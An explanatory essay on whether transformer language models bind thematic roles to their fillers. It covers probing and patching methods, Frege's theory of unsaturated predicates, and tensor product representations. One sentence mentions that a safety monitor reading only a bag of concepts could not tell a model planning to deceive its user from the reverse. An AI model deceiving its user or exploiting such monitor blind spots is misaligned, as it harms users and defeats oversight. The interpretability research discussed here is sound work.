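# Whether language models represent argument slots separately from what fills them

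## What does it mean to separate an argument slot from its filler?

In linguistics and logic, an argument slot is a place that an expression leaves open for something else to fill. The verb in "The lawyer saved the author" has two, one for the saver and one for the person saved. An expression with such slots is a predicate, and the items that occupy them are fillers. The logician Gottlob Frege called predicates "unsaturated", meaning incomplete until an argument is supplied. Swapping the fillers gives "The author saved the lawyer", which has the same words but reports a different event. Anyone who understands both sentences must therefore keep track of which filler is in which slot, as well as which words occur. Whatever keeps track of this is called binding, and cognitive scientists have long asked how the brain does it.

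Language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, must also keep track of who did what to whom. In tests reported in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's freely downloadable model GPT-OSS correctly turned active English sentences into passive ones 94% of the time, which it could hardly do without tracking these roles. But the score doesn't show whether the model represents "the one who saves" separately from any particular saver or only stores a large number of particular cases.

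### Position, grammatical role and thematic role

The example of the lawyer and the author comes from *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* by Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), who wrote 94 sentences of this kind and edited each one. Besides the reversed version, they made a passive one, "The author was saved by the lawyer", which swaps the positions of the two nouns but describes the same event as the original.

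The passive is useful because a noun's slot can be defined in more than one way. The lawyer can be called the first noun, based on position; the subject, based on grammatical role, which syntax defines; or the agent (the one who acts), based on thematic role, which meaning defines. The author's thematic role is patient (the one acted on). These definitions all agree in a plain active sentence with two participants. In the passive, the author is both the first noun and the subject, but the lawyer is still the agent, inside a phrase with "by". A cleft, a sentence that moves one noun to the front for emphasis, separates position from grammatical role instead.

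| Sentence | First noun | Subject of the verb | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | lawyer | lawyer | lawyer |
| The author saved the lawyer | author | author | author |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | author | author | lawyer |
| It was the author that the lawyer saved | author | lawyer | lawyer |

Suppose a researcher finds a pattern inside a model that picks out the agent in thousands of active sentences. The pattern may mark the first noun rather than the agent, and only sentences like the last two in the table can expose the mistake. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote their test sentences in groups of four, so that the same noun appears as agent and as patient, and in each role both first and second.

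Few linguists doubt that someone who knows the verb "eat" knows about an eater and a thing eaten, but they disagree more about whether eaters, savers and kickers all share one general thematic role, agent. Rissman and Majid (2019), in *Thematic roles*, reviewed studies of adults, children and infants and found strong evidence that people have general categories for agents and patients, but no clear evidence of one for instruments. A slot may therefore be narrow, like the saver, or broad, like the agent. A model with a slot for savers but none for agents in general would still represent that slot separately from the people who fill it.

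### Where to look in a transformer, and how

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are usually words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it, so the vector after the tenth layer is the original plus everything the ten layers added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream.

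Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. Multi-layer perceptrons work on each token separately. Attention heads read from the residual stream of one token and write to that of another. Anything the model adds to the vector for "author" because of the word "saved" therefore has to arrive through attention heads, either directly or by way of other tokens.

GPT-2 Small, one of the models that Denning and colleagues studied, has 12 layers, each of which produces a vector of 768 numbers for every token. If every word is a single token, "The lawyer saved the author." has six tokens, including the full stop, so the layers produce 72 vectors for it. Information about who saved whom might be in only some of these vectors.

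Researchers mostly examine two vectors, the one at the noun itself and the one at the end of the sentence. These can hold quite different information, because in most language models a token's vector draws only on that token and earlier ones. For example, the vector at "lawyer" is the same in "The lawyer saved the author" and "The lawyer was saved by the author", because the model has processed only "The lawyer" at that point. No method can tell from that vector whether the lawyer did the saving. The whole sentence first becomes available at the final full stop, which is one reason McCoy and colleagues looked there. BERT, an older model from Google, is an exception because it processes text in both directions, so even the vector at the first noun can contain information about the verb that follows.

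Researchers often find out what a vector contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the vector. For the lawyer's role, they would collect vectors from many sentences, label each one "agent" or "patient", and fit a weight for each number in the vector so that the weighted sum predicts the label. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors contain information about the role.

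*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, gives several reasons for caution about probe results. The model's later layers may never use the information the probe found. The probe may have learned something that only correlates with the role, as position does in active sentences. And a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise. One check on this last problem is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, the 95% is very weak evidence that the activations represent the role.

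In an intervention, researchers go further by changing the vectors and observing the output. In amnesic probing, they subtract the part of a vector that lies along the probe's direction and see whether the model gets worse at its task. In activation patching, they might run the model on "The author saved the lawyer", copy part of a vector, and put it in the corresponding place while the model processes "The lawyer saved the author". If the model now answers that the author did the saving, the copied part carried the information and the model used it. An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model that performs just as well after a deletion may have had the same information somewhere else.

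### Three hypotheses about binding

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a vector could encode a sentence like the one about the lawyer.

It could be a bag of concepts. Each concept has its own vector, which one can write as *e*(lawyer), *e*(saved) and *e*(author), and the code for the sentence is their sum:

*e*(lawyer) + *e*(saved) + *e*(author)

Sums do not depend on order, so the reversed sentence gets the same code. McCoy and colleagues built their simple test sentences from 80 occupation nouns and 16 verbs. For each verb, two different nouns can fill the two slots in 80 × 79 = 6,320 ways. A bag of concepts gives these sentences only 3,160 codes, because each shares its code with its reversal.

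A bag is enough to distinguish "The lawyer saved the author" from "The judge saved the author". If it includes small words such as "was" and "by", it is also enough to distinguish an active sentence from a passive one, but not to determine who saved whom in either. Bags combined with some knowledge of the world can support correct guesses about roles, since in "The chef boiled the egg" only the chef could plausibly do the boiling. Denning and colleagues excluded that shortcut by using reversible sentences, in which either noun could plausibly be the agent. Reversals can also matter outside the laboratory. Dawlah and colleagues note that a safety monitor given only a bag of concepts could not distinguish a model that plans to deceive its user from a user who plans to deceive the model.

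Models respond differently to a sentence and its reversal, so they must represent more than a bag of concepts. But a single vector, or part of one, could still hold only a bag of concepts.

Under the hypothesis of atomic pairs, the model stores a separate item for each combination of filler and slot. The code for the sentence is then the sum of *e*(lawyer-as-agent), *e*(saved) and *e*(author-as-patient). The reversed sentence has different items for the lawyer and the author, so it gets a different code. The hyphens are slightly misleading, because an atomic item has no parts. Nothing in this scheme requires lawyer-as-agent to resemble lawyer-as-patient any more than it resembles painter-as-patient.

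Systematic binding also distinguishes the two sentences, but with reusable parts. The model has one vector for each noun, one for each slot, and a rule that combines any noun with any slot. The best-known candidate for the rule is the tensor product, which multiplies the two vectors together.

| Hypothesis | Tells a sentence from its reversal? | Items for 80 nouns and 2 slots | Items for 80 nouns and 32 slots |
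|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of concepts | No | 80 | 80 |
| Atomic pairs | Yes | 160 | 2,560 |
| Systematic binding | Yes | 82, plus a rule | 112, plus a rule |

The last column covers the case where each of the 16 verbs has two narrow slots of its own, such as the saver and the one saved. With 50,000 words and 100 slots, atomic pairs require five million items, while systematic binding requires 50,100. McCoy and colleagues cite the number of items required as a reason to doubt that language models use atomic pairs. This argument is reasonable for language as a whole but weak for any given experiment. Saving 78 items is negligible for a network with billions of parameters, and a model doesn't need to store pairs it never encounters.

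The two hypotheses make different predictions about pairs that were absent from the model's training text. Suppose the word "blacksmith" appears there only as a patient. Under systematic binding, the model can use the rule to form blacksmith-as-agent from parts it already has. If pairs are atomic, the model has no stored item for blacksmith-as-agent and no way to form one. For pairs that did appear in training, both schemes can give all the same answers. A model might also use both, perhaps with stored items for common pairs and a rule for the rest, and McCoy and colleagues allow for that possibility.

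### Four claims that need different evidence

The statement that a model "represents who did what to whom" can mean at least four things.

Separating a slot from its filler can mean that the role can be decoded from the model's representations. The evidence for this is a probe that identifies the agent in sentences it was not fitted to, including passives and clefts, and does much better than the same probe fitted to random labels. A model that represents each role-filler pair as a single unit would pass this test as easily as one that binds roles to fillers systematically, since a probe can learn a list of items as well as a rule.

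Separating an argument slot from its filler can mean that the model's vectors have separable parts for each. Researchers can test this by trying to rebuild those vectors from one vector per noun and one per slot, combined by a fixed formula.

Separating a slot from its filler can mean that the code extends to new pairings of the two. The test is to fit the probe or formula without any sentences in which the lawyer is the agent, then apply it to sentences in which the lawyer is the agent. Successful decoding does not guarantee success on this test. Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on sentence-final vectors from three models. The probes identified the role almost without error when training and test sentences had the same two nouns, such as "doctor" and "nurse". On a pair of nouns held out of training, the probes did worse than chance, which they attributed to the probe's set-up.

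Separable parts do not guarantee it either. McCoy and colleagues give the example of word2vec, a 2013 program that stores one vector per word in a table. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if the entries had parts. But if "queen" had been missing from the training text, the table would have had no sensible entry for it. The regularity holds only for words in the training text. Similarly, the regularity in language models could hold only for pairs of fillers and slots that appeared in training. "New" is therefore ambiguous in these experiments, because McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs from the formula they were fitting, but those pairs may have appeared many times in the language models' training text.

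Finally, separating a slot from its filler can mean that the model relies on the code. Only an intervention can test this directly. For example, researchers could edit the vectors so that the lawyer moves from agent to patient, ask the model who needed saving, and check whether the answer changes to the lawyer. Even if it does, the model might still be using atomic pairs, because it can rely on a single stored item for lawyer-as-patient just as heavily as on a combination of two parts.

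## What did Frege mean by an unsaturated predicate?

Frege took the idea from mathematics. Textbooks of the time explained a function of *x* as an expression containing the letter *x*, such as "2*x*³ + *x*". Frege, in *Function and Concept*, a lecture of January 1891, objected that this confuses a sign with what it stands for. The expression "2·1³ + 1" stands for the number 3 and "2·4³ + 4" for 132, so if functions were what such expressions stand for, functions would just be numbers. The function is what the two expressions share once we take out the 1s and the 4s:

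2·( )³ +

Frege called this remainder incomplete, or "unsaturated". The number that completes it is the argument, and the result is the value of the function for that argument. The letter *x* only shows where the argument's sign must go. Frege insisted that the argument is not part of the function, and gave the example of 2 + *x* − *x*. Its value is 2 for every argument, so if the argument were part of the function, the function would be the number 2.

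### From numbers to sentences

Frege then let functions have values other than numbers. Filling the gap in "( )² = 1" with −1, 0, 1 and 2 gives equations that are true, false, true and false. He treated truth and falsity as the values of this function, and called any function whose value is always a truth-value a concept. A concept in Frege's sense is what a predicate stands for, not an idea in someone's mind or an item in a bag of concepts.

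Sentences about people work the same way. "Caesar conquered Gaul" splits into "Caesar", which is complete, and "conquered Gaul", which has an empty place where a name should go. Removing "the lawyer" from "The lawyer saved the author" leaves "( ) saved the author". (Frege counts "the lawyer" as a name because a singular phrase with the definite article stands for an object.) If we remove both names, two gaps remain. Logicians mark them with different Greek letters, as in "ξ saved ζ", because different things may fill them. The gaps are the slots and the arguments are the fillers. Frege also required every function to have a value for every object, so anyone who defines the plus sign must settle what "the Sun + 1" stands for, though the choice hardly matters.

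Frege began to distinguish names from predicates this sharply only in the years just after his first book on logic, *Begriffsschrift* (1879), according to Heck and May in *The Function Is Unsaturated*. In that book, a function was whatever part of an expression one held fixed while imagining the rest replaced. In "John swims", one could replace "John" and call "swims" the function, or replace "swims" and call "John" the function, so neither part had a gap that the other lacked.

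Reviewers then dismissed the book as a clumsy repetition of George Boole's logic, and Frege wrote several replies. In one, from 1881, he began with the judgement that 2⁴ = 16 and imagined replacing the 2 with other numbers. This gave him the concept "fourth root of 16", which has an empty place for a number. On his later view, John can't be a function. Swimming can still be the argument, but the function is then "( ) is something John does", and only a predicate can fill its gap. Frege called functions like this one second-level and functions that take objects first-level.

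### Sense and reference

In *The Composition of Thoughts*, Heck and May reconstruct the puzzle this left Frege about what whole sentences mean. Suppose that a name contributes only the object it names, and that a predicate contributes a function from objects to the contents of sentences. "The Morning Star is a planet" and "The Evening Star is a planet" then apply the same function to the same object, Venus, so they must have the same content. But their contents differ, since someone who doesn't know that the Morning Star is the Evening Star might accept the first sentence and reject the second.

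Frege solved this by distinguishing the truth-values that the functions yield from what sentences tell us. Every expression has a reference, which is what it stands for, and a sense, which is the way it presents that thing. "The Morning Star" refers to Venus and presents it, roughly, as the last heavenly body visible in the morning. A sentence refers to its truth-value, and its sense is a thought. Frege used "thought" to mean a content that is true or false and that many people can share, rather than an episode of thinking. He explained in *Ueber Sinn und Bedeutung* that a sign has a definite sense and the sense has a definite referent, but one referent may have many signs.

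Unsaturatedness is fairly easy to understand at the level of reference. "ξ is a planet" stands for a function that maps Venus to truth and Sirius to falsity, and it needs an argument before it has a value. The value need not contain the function or the argument. For example, the function "the capital of ξ" maps Sweden to Stockholm, but Sweden is not a part of Stockholm. Reference is also very coarse. "ξ² − 1" and "(ξ + 1)(ξ − 1)" stand for the same function because they have the same value for every number. Similarly, all true sentences refer to the same thing.

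The dispute is about sense. Price, in *Frege's Unmanageable Thing*, quotes a remark by Frege that unsaturatedness really belongs to the realm of sense, and that symbols get it from there. Yet Frege never defined it for senses, and warned that "complete" and "unsaturated" were only figures of speech. Heck and May start from the expressions. They take the basic fact to be syntactic, namely that a predicate always occurs with the right number of arguments of the right types. Price objects that this reverses Frege's stated order. Price seems right about what Frege wrote, but the syntactic claim at least has a clear meaning.

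### Why a thought is not a list

Frege used unsaturated senses to explain why a thought is a single whole and not just a list of parts. Philosophers call this the problem of the unity of the proposition.

Heck and May show why the simplest answers fail. A mere collection of senses can't distinguish "Alex loves Toni" from "Toni loves Alex". An ordered list, ⟨Toni, loves, Alex⟩, can, but a list is not true or false. For example, nothing in the ordered pair of the senses of "the Morning Star" and "is a planet" makes it true if the Morning Star is a planet, rather than if it is not a planet or is the only planet. Someone could lay down a convention for reading such pairs, but the convention would then supply what the theory was supposed to explain.

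Frege's own argument comes near the end of "On Concept and Object", his 1892 reply to the philosopher Benno Kerry. The phrases "the number 2" and "the concept prime number" are both complete, and putting them side by side does not make a sentence. Putting "falls under" between them does: "The number 2 falls under the concept prime number." But "falls under" has two gaps of its own. If we replace it with a complete phrase, "the relation of an object to the concept it falls under", we have three names in a row and still no sentence. Adding more names never produces one, a problem philosophers know as Bradley's regress. Frege concluded that at least one part of any thought must be unsaturated.

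The argument gives good reason to think that whatever joins the parts can't be one more part of the same kind, but it is weaker as an argument about predicates in particular. Frege admitted that one could treat concepts as objects and leave the joining to "falls under", but he thought this pointless because an unsaturated part would still be needed. Price adds that the passage is about parts of thoughts, while concepts belong to the level of reference and are never parts of thoughts. Getting from incomplete senses to incomplete concepts takes a further step, which Frege does not spell out.

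### Two readings of a predicate's sense

On one reading, the sense of a predicate helps to make up a thought by being itself a function. The sense of "ξ is hot" takes the sense of "Austin" as its argument and gives the thought that Austin is hot as its value. The logicians Alonzo Church and Peter Geach held versions of this view, and Pickel (2021), in *The Functional Composition of Sense*, derives it from two rules that Frege accepted.

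The first rule says that the reference of a complex expression is the value of a function for an argument, as with "the capital of Sweden". The second covers reports of what people believe. "Ben believes that Austin is hot" may be true while "Ben believes that the capital of Texas is hot" is false, although Austin is the capital of Texas. Frege explained this by saying that words after "believes that" refer to their usual senses. Write R\* for the reference an expression has in that position, and S for its usual sense. The first rule gives

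R\*(Austin is hot) = R\*(ξ is hot) applied to R\*(Austin)

By the second rule, R\* and S are the same for each expression, so we can replace one with the other throughout:

S(Austin is hot) = S(ξ is hot) applied to S(Austin)

Pickel must also assume that "Austin is hot" has the same structure inside the report as outside it. The conclusion then follows, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. The philosopher Michael Dummett changed the second rule. He proposed that a predicate in a belief report refers to a function that corresponds to its sense, while the sense is an object. Dejnožka (2022) records that Dummett later withdrew the claim that senses are objects. Kevin Klement, another interpreter of Frege, kept the second rule but held that senses combine by their own operation, which is similar to applying a function but distinct from it. On his view a predicate's sense is neither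 a function nor an object, although Frege said that everything is one or the other.

On the rival reading, a thought is a whole made of senses, and the predicate's sense is an incomplete part of it. Frege often wrote this way. He said that a sentence's structure can serve as a picture of the structure of the thought, and he kept speaking of the parts of thoughts after he had stopped speaking of the parts of references. But he also said that this talk of parts was figurative.

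Heck and May defend the second reading with the puzzle about Venus. They argue that Frege wanted to explain why the two planet sentences *must* express different thoughts, given that "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" differ in sense. Functions can't explain this necessity, because a function may have the same value for different arguments. "ξ is a planet" maps both Venus and Mars to truth, and a function on senses could likewise map two different senses to one thought. One could stipulate that it never does, but nothing would justify the stipulation. If senses are parts of thoughts, though, replacing one sense with a different one must produce a different thought.

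Heck and May see no need for anything extra to hold the senses in a thought together. The sense of a name presents an object, the sense of a predicate presents a function from objects to truth-values, and that function applies to that object. To think that the Morning Star is a planet is to think that a function maps an object to truth, with the function and the object each presented in a particular way. On this account, a predicate's sense is unsaturated only because the function it presents is unsaturated.

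Pickel replies that Frege did not stick to the principle that a difference in structure makes a difference in thought. Frege said that "A and B" expresses the same thought as "B and A", and that "A" expresses the same thought as its double negation. The functional reading easily allows for such cases, whereas defenders of structured thoughts tend to call them slips. Neither reading fits everything Frege wrote. The functional reading follows more directly from his rules, while the structured reading better explains why he needed senses. Pickel suggests that Frege may never have decided how finely to distinguish thoughts.

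### One thought, several analyses

Frege also held that one and the same thought can split into function and argument in several ways. The thought about the lawyer and the author allows at least these:

| Argument | Function | The thought, put to match |
|---|---|---|
| the lawyer | ξ saved the author | The lawyer is someone who saved the author |
| the author | the lawyer saved ζ | The author is someone the lawyer saved |
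| the lawyer, the author | ξ saved ζ | The lawyer stands to the author as saver to saved |
| ξ saved ζ | a second-level function | Saving is something the lawyer did to the author |

Frege mentions the active and passive forms of a verb as a familiar way of changing which part of a thought is the subject. He says the thought alone does not determine its subject. In his more drastic example, "There is at least one square root of 4" is a claim about a concept, that something falls under it, but one can also express the same thought as a claim about the number 4, that it is the square of something.

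This freedom is a problem for anyone who thinks that thoughts have parts. We can get "The lawyer saved the lawyer" by putting "the lawyer" into the gap of "ξ saved the lawyer", or into both gaps of "ξ saved ξ". The first predicate is true of everyone who saved the lawyer, and the second of everyone who saved themselves, so they differ in reference and therefore in sense. It is then unclear which of the two senses is part of the thought. Pickel uses an identity statement of the same shape, "γ = γ", to argue against the principle that Heck and May rely on, because the same name seems to produce one thought with either of two different predicates.

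Dummett distinguished between simple and complex predicates. A simple predicate is a word, such as "saved", that people learn and then combine with names to build sentences. A complex predicate is what remains when we remove one or more occurrences of a name from a sentence. One example is "ξ saved ξ", which is a pattern shared by "The lawyer saved the lawyer" and "The author saved the author", rather than a string of words we could cut out of either. We can understand either sentence without noticing the pattern, but we need it to see that the sentence implies that someone saved themselves.

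Dummett could therefore say that a thought has a single analysis into the parts one must grasp to understand it, and many decompositions into function and argument. Heck and May similarly say that different decompositions may group the same parts differently. This is an attractive account of how people understand sentences, but it is harder to find in Frege. Pickel points out that Frege's rules for building formulas let a predicate made by removing names be used directly to build new sentences, and Dummett conceded that Frege had tacitly treated simple predicates like complex ones. The distinction between simple and complex predicates also affects what a gap is. In "ξ saved ξ" the gaps are inside the predicate and belong to its identity, since filling them with two different names would give a different predicate, whereas the word "saved" has no gap inside it and only requires names around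 it.

### The concept *horse*

On Frege's view, concepts are unsaturated and the things names stand for are not, so no name stands for a concept. Kerry offered the sentence "the concept 'horse' is a concept easily attained" as a counterexample. Frege replied that "the concept *horse*" stands for an object because it begins with a definite article, and that the concept *horse* is therefore not a concept. He conceded that this was awkward, since the city of Berlin is a city and the volcano Vesuvius is a volcano, but he blamed this on language.

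The same problem prevents Frege from stating his own doctrine in the ordinary way. "The concept *horse*" is a name, so anyone who says that the concept *horse* is unsaturated has said something about an object rather than a concept. Frege admitted that his words, taken literally, sometimes missed his thought, and he asked his readers not to begrudge him a pinch of salt.

Some evidence for the doctrine comes from which expressions can replace each other. "There is at least one square root of 4" makes sense, but it stops making sense if we replace "square root of 4" with "the concept *square root of 4*". Frege makes the same point with "There is Julius Caesar", which he calls senseless rather than false. So names and predicates aren't always interchangeable. But this is a fact about expressions, and it doesn't follow that what a predicate stands for can't be named.

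Price looks for a meaning of "unsaturated" that would close this gap in the argument, and finds none. Concepts may literally contain empty places, but so does a piece of Emmental, and we can name that. Concepts may be unable to exist without objects, but sets can't exist without their members either, and sets are objects. We may arrive at concepts only by analysing whole thoughts, but Frege said the same of every part of a thought, including what names contribute. Others have tried to repair the doctrine. Akçelik (2022), in *The Structure and Unity of Atomic Fregean Thoughts*, proposes that "the concept *horse*" can stand for a concept after all, in sentences that mention the concept instead of using it. Price's results suggest that one can accept Frege's claim that a thought needs something more than a list of complete items without accepting his claim that this something is unnameable.

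### Two meanings of "unsaturated"

Some of the confusion may come from the word "unsaturated" itself. The philosopher Peter Simons argued in 1981 that calling an expression unsaturated can mean either that it can't exist alone, as a grin can't exist without a face, or that it is a functor. In categorial grammar, a functor is an expression that combines with others of given kinds to form a new expression of a given kind. "Slept" combines with one name to form a sentence, "saved" combines with two, and "not" turns one sentence into another.

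A functor may be able to exist alone. The word "saved" needs two names to make a sentence, but someone can print it on a card by itself. The pattern "ξ saved ξ", by contrast, can't appear on a card without something in its places, even if only letters. Simons thought that distinguishing these two meanings of "unsaturated" would settle a dispute between Dummett and Geach about what predicates are.

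Simons also used the first meaning to explain unity, drawing on Edmund Husserl. On this account, a whole holds together because at least one of its parts can't exist outside a whole of that kind. Price objects that the sense of a name seems to need a thought just as much as the sense of a predicate does, so dependence doesn't single out predicates. Price also objects that a part that must belong to some thought need not belong to any particular one. Even if the sense of "saved" can exist only within thoughts, that doesn't explain why it has joined with the senses of "the lawyer" and "the author", let alone why the lawyer is the one who did the saving.

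### Evans's Generality Constraint

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed the Generality Constraint, which is much weaker than Frege's requirement that every predicate be true or false of every object. Under Evans's constraint, if someone can think that *a* is F and has an idea of what it is to be G, then they can think that *a* is G. And if they can think about *b*, they can think that *b* is F. Applied to relations, the constraint implies that anyone who can think that the lawyer saved the author can also think that the author saved the lawyer. Evans did not extend it to every combination. Someone who can think about the number 2 and about sleep need not be able to think that the number 2 is asleep.

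Evans accepted the constraint because he held that thinking a thought involves separate abilities. To think that the lawyer is brave, someone must be able to think about the lawyer and to think of something as brave, and they can use each ability in other thoughts. He preferred to speak of abilities rather than parts, so one can accept the constraint whether one takes the senses of predicates to be functions or incomplete pieces.

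The constraint also treats names and predicates alike, requiring both to recombine freely but not requiring either to contain a gap. Someone could satisfy it with complete items for "lawyer" and "saved" and a separate means of joining them, an arrangement that Frege thought only moved the difficulty elsewhere. The constraint rules out a thinker whose thoughts are unrelated wholes and who can think that the lawyer saved the author but not that the author saved the lawyer. A thinker who happened to have a separate, unstructured item for every possible combination would technically satisfy it, but would lack the shared abilities that were Evans's reason for proposing it.

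## How could a vector keep slots and fillers apart?

Evans's constraint describes what a thinker with reusable parts can do, but not how anything could store the parts. A neural network stores only numbers, and the simplest way to put several things into one list of numbers is to add them up. Suppose that the vector for "lawyer" is (1, 0) and the vector for "author" is (0, 1). Leaving the verb aside for now, "The lawyer saved the author" becomes

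(1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)

and "The author saved the lawyer" becomes (0, 1) + (1, 0), which is (1, 1) again. Such a sum is a bag of concepts, so the two sentences share a code.

An advantage of sums is that their contents are easy to check. To find out whether (1, 1) contains "lawyer", one takes its inner product with the vector for "lawyer", multiplying the two number by number and adding up the results. This gives 1 here, and would give 0 for an absent word whose vector is perpendicular to those in the sum. A good code for sentences would keep this advantage and also record which word is in which slot.

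### Multiplying fillers by roles

The cognitive scientist Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave each slot a vector of its own, the role vector, and multiplied it with the filler's vector before adding anything up. The multiplication is the tensor product. It multiplies every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector and arranges the results in a grid, with a row for each number in the filler vector and a column for each number in the role vector. If *f* is a filler vector written as a column and *r*ᵀ is a role vector written as a row, the grid is the matrix *f r*ᵀ. The code for a sentence is the sum of these matrices over all its pairs:

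*M* = *f*₁*r*₁ᵀ + *f*₂*r*₂ᵀ + …

This is a tensor product representation, or TPR. In an example with the lawyer and the author, the role vector could be (1, 0) for the agent and (1, 1) for the patient.

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| lawyer as agent | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| author as patient | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Sum: "The lawyer saved the author" | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| author as agent | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
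| lawyer as patient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sum: "The author saved the lawyer" | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The two sentences now have different codes, although both codes come from the same four vectors.

Getting a filler back out is called unbinding. It takes an unbinding vector for each slot, chosen so that its inner product with that slot's role vector is 1 and its inner product with every other role vector is 0. For the agent, (1, −1) works, since its inner product with (1, 0) is 1 and its inner product with (1, 1) is 1 − 1 = 0. For the patient, (0, 1) works. To find the agent of the first sentence, we multiply its matrix by (1, −1), which means taking the inner product with each row:

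top row: 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1

bottom row: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The result is (1, 0), the lawyer. Multiplying the same matrix by (0, 1) gives (0, 1), the author. With the matrix for the reversed sentence, the same two unbinding vectors give the author as agent and the lawyer as patient.

This works because multiplying *f r*ᵀ by an unbinding vector *u* gives *f* times the inner product of *r* and *u*. That inner product is 1 for the right role and 0 for the wrong one, so only the right role's filler remains. The calculation uses no information about the filler, so a TPR is a case of systematic binding. For example, if we give "blacksmith" the vector (3, 2) and put it in either slot, the unbinding vector for that slot returns (3, 2), even though we chose the unbinding vectors before we added "blacksmith".

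### When unbinding is exact

Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact if each slot has only one filler and the role vectors in use are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The filler vectors can be arbitrarily similar, as long as they are not identical.

Only two vectors of two numbers can be independent, so a third slot's role vector would have to be a combination of the first two. If we add an instrument slot with the role vector (2, 1), which is the sum of the agent and patient vectors, a ladder in the instrument slot gets the same code as a ladder that is both agent and patient. In general, role vectors need at least as many numbers as there are slots.

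A cruder way to unbind is to multiply the matrix by the role vector itself. This avoids having to work out the unbinding vectors, and it returns the right filler, apart from its length, if the role vectors are all perpendicular. In the example they are at 45 degrees to each other, so the fillers get mixed. Multiplying the matrix for "The lawyer saved the author" by the patient vector gives (1, 2), which is twice the author vector plus the lawyer vector. Multiplying it by the agent vector gives (1, 1), which contains both nouns equally and so doesn't identify the agent. Smolensky called the unwanted part intrusion, and showed that it depends on the angle between the role vectors and on their lengths. Because intrusion grows gradually as the role vectors get closer in direction, a network with too many slots becomes less accurate instead of failing at a fixed limit. McCoy and colleagues note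 that unbinding can be very accurate in practice even without linear independence.

Longer sentences cause a different problem. In "The lawyer saved the author and the judge thanked the chef", two people are agents and two are patients. If we add up all four pairs, unbinding the agent returns the lawyer plus the judge, and the code is the same as for "The lawyer saved the chef and the judge thanked the author". Smolensky described the same confusion with pairs of letters, where *ab* together with *cd* has the same code as *ad* together with *cb*.

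One remedy is to use narrower slots, such as the saver and the thanker. The role vector for the saver can be the product of a vector for "saved" and a vector for "agent". This keeps the parts reusable, but the resulting vectors grow quickly. With 100 numbers per vector, a noun times a role takes 10,000 numbers, and a noun times a verb times a role takes a million. A sentence that reports two acts of saving would need another factor to tell them apart.

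### Adding a role instead of multiplying by it

Adding the role vector to the filler vector would take far fewer dimensions. With the same four vectors, the lawyer is (2, 0) as agent and (2, 1) as patient, while the author is (1, 1) as agent and (1, 2) as patient. All four sums are different, so this code works as long as each noun has its own vector, as it does in a transformer. GPT-2 encodes position this way, by adding a vector for "fifth token" to the vector of whatever token comes fifth.

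The code fails when one vector has to hold two pairs. "The lawyer saved the author" becomes (2, 0) + (1, 2) = (3, 2), and "The author saved the lawyer" becomes (1, 1) + (2, 1) = (3, 2). The sum shows that there was an agent, a patient, a lawyer and an author, but not who saved whom. An additive code could therefore mark roles at the nouns, but it could not distinguish the two sentences at the final full stop.

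A probe can also distinguish additive from multiplicative codes. In the additive code, moving a noun from agent to patient always changes its vector by the same amount, (0, 1). In the TPR, the change depends on the noun. The top right number goes from 0 to 1 for the lawyer, and the bottom right number does for the author.

The same holds for whole sentences. The matrix for "The lawyer saved the author" minus the matrix for its reversal is

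(lawyer − author)(agent − patient)ᵀ

which depends on the two nouns as well as the two roles. A probe trained to distinguish "The doctor saved the nurse" from its reversal may therefore learn a direction that is useless for the lawyer and the author, even if the code underneath is perfectly systematic. The probes of Dawlah and colleagues, which did worse than chance on a held-out pair of nouns, may have failed partly for this reason. To test for a TPR fairly, a probe has to be able to take the noun into account.

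### From a matrix to a model's vector

The residual stream holds vectors rather than grids, and a trained network probably won't arrange its numbers as neatly as the example does. McCoy and colleagues therefore use linearly transformed TPRs. They write the grid out as a list *x*, which for "The lawyer saved the author" would be (1, 0, 1, 1), and compute *Wx* + *b*, where the matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every sentence. *W* can make the list longer or shorter and can stretch and rotate it, so the individual numbers in the result may mean nothing to a human reader. But if *W* preserves all the information in *x*, we can still recover *x* by subtracting *b* and undoing *W*, and then unbind.

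*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) points out that all these steps are linear, so a single linear probe can carry them out. If a model's vectors are transformed TPRs, a probe that names the agent and a probe that names the patient differ only in their unbinding vector. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) found shared parts of this kind in the probes for a model trained on the board game Othello.

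There is a simpler way to write such a code. Multiplying by a role vector and then by *W* amounts to multiplying the filler by one fixed matrix per slot, so the code for a sentence is

*A f*(agent) + *B f*(patient) + *b*

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call the general form additive matrix binding. They consider it plausible for transformers because attention heads also multiply what they copy by fixed matrices. They add that the match isn't exact, since nothing guarantees that different heads' matrices keep their outputs apart.

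In this form, the vectors for the lawyer as agent and as patient can be nearly perpendicular, and a researcher who found them separately might conclude that each combination of noun and role has its own unrelated vector. A single matrix that turns every noun's agent vector into its patient vector would be evidence that the combinations are systematically related.

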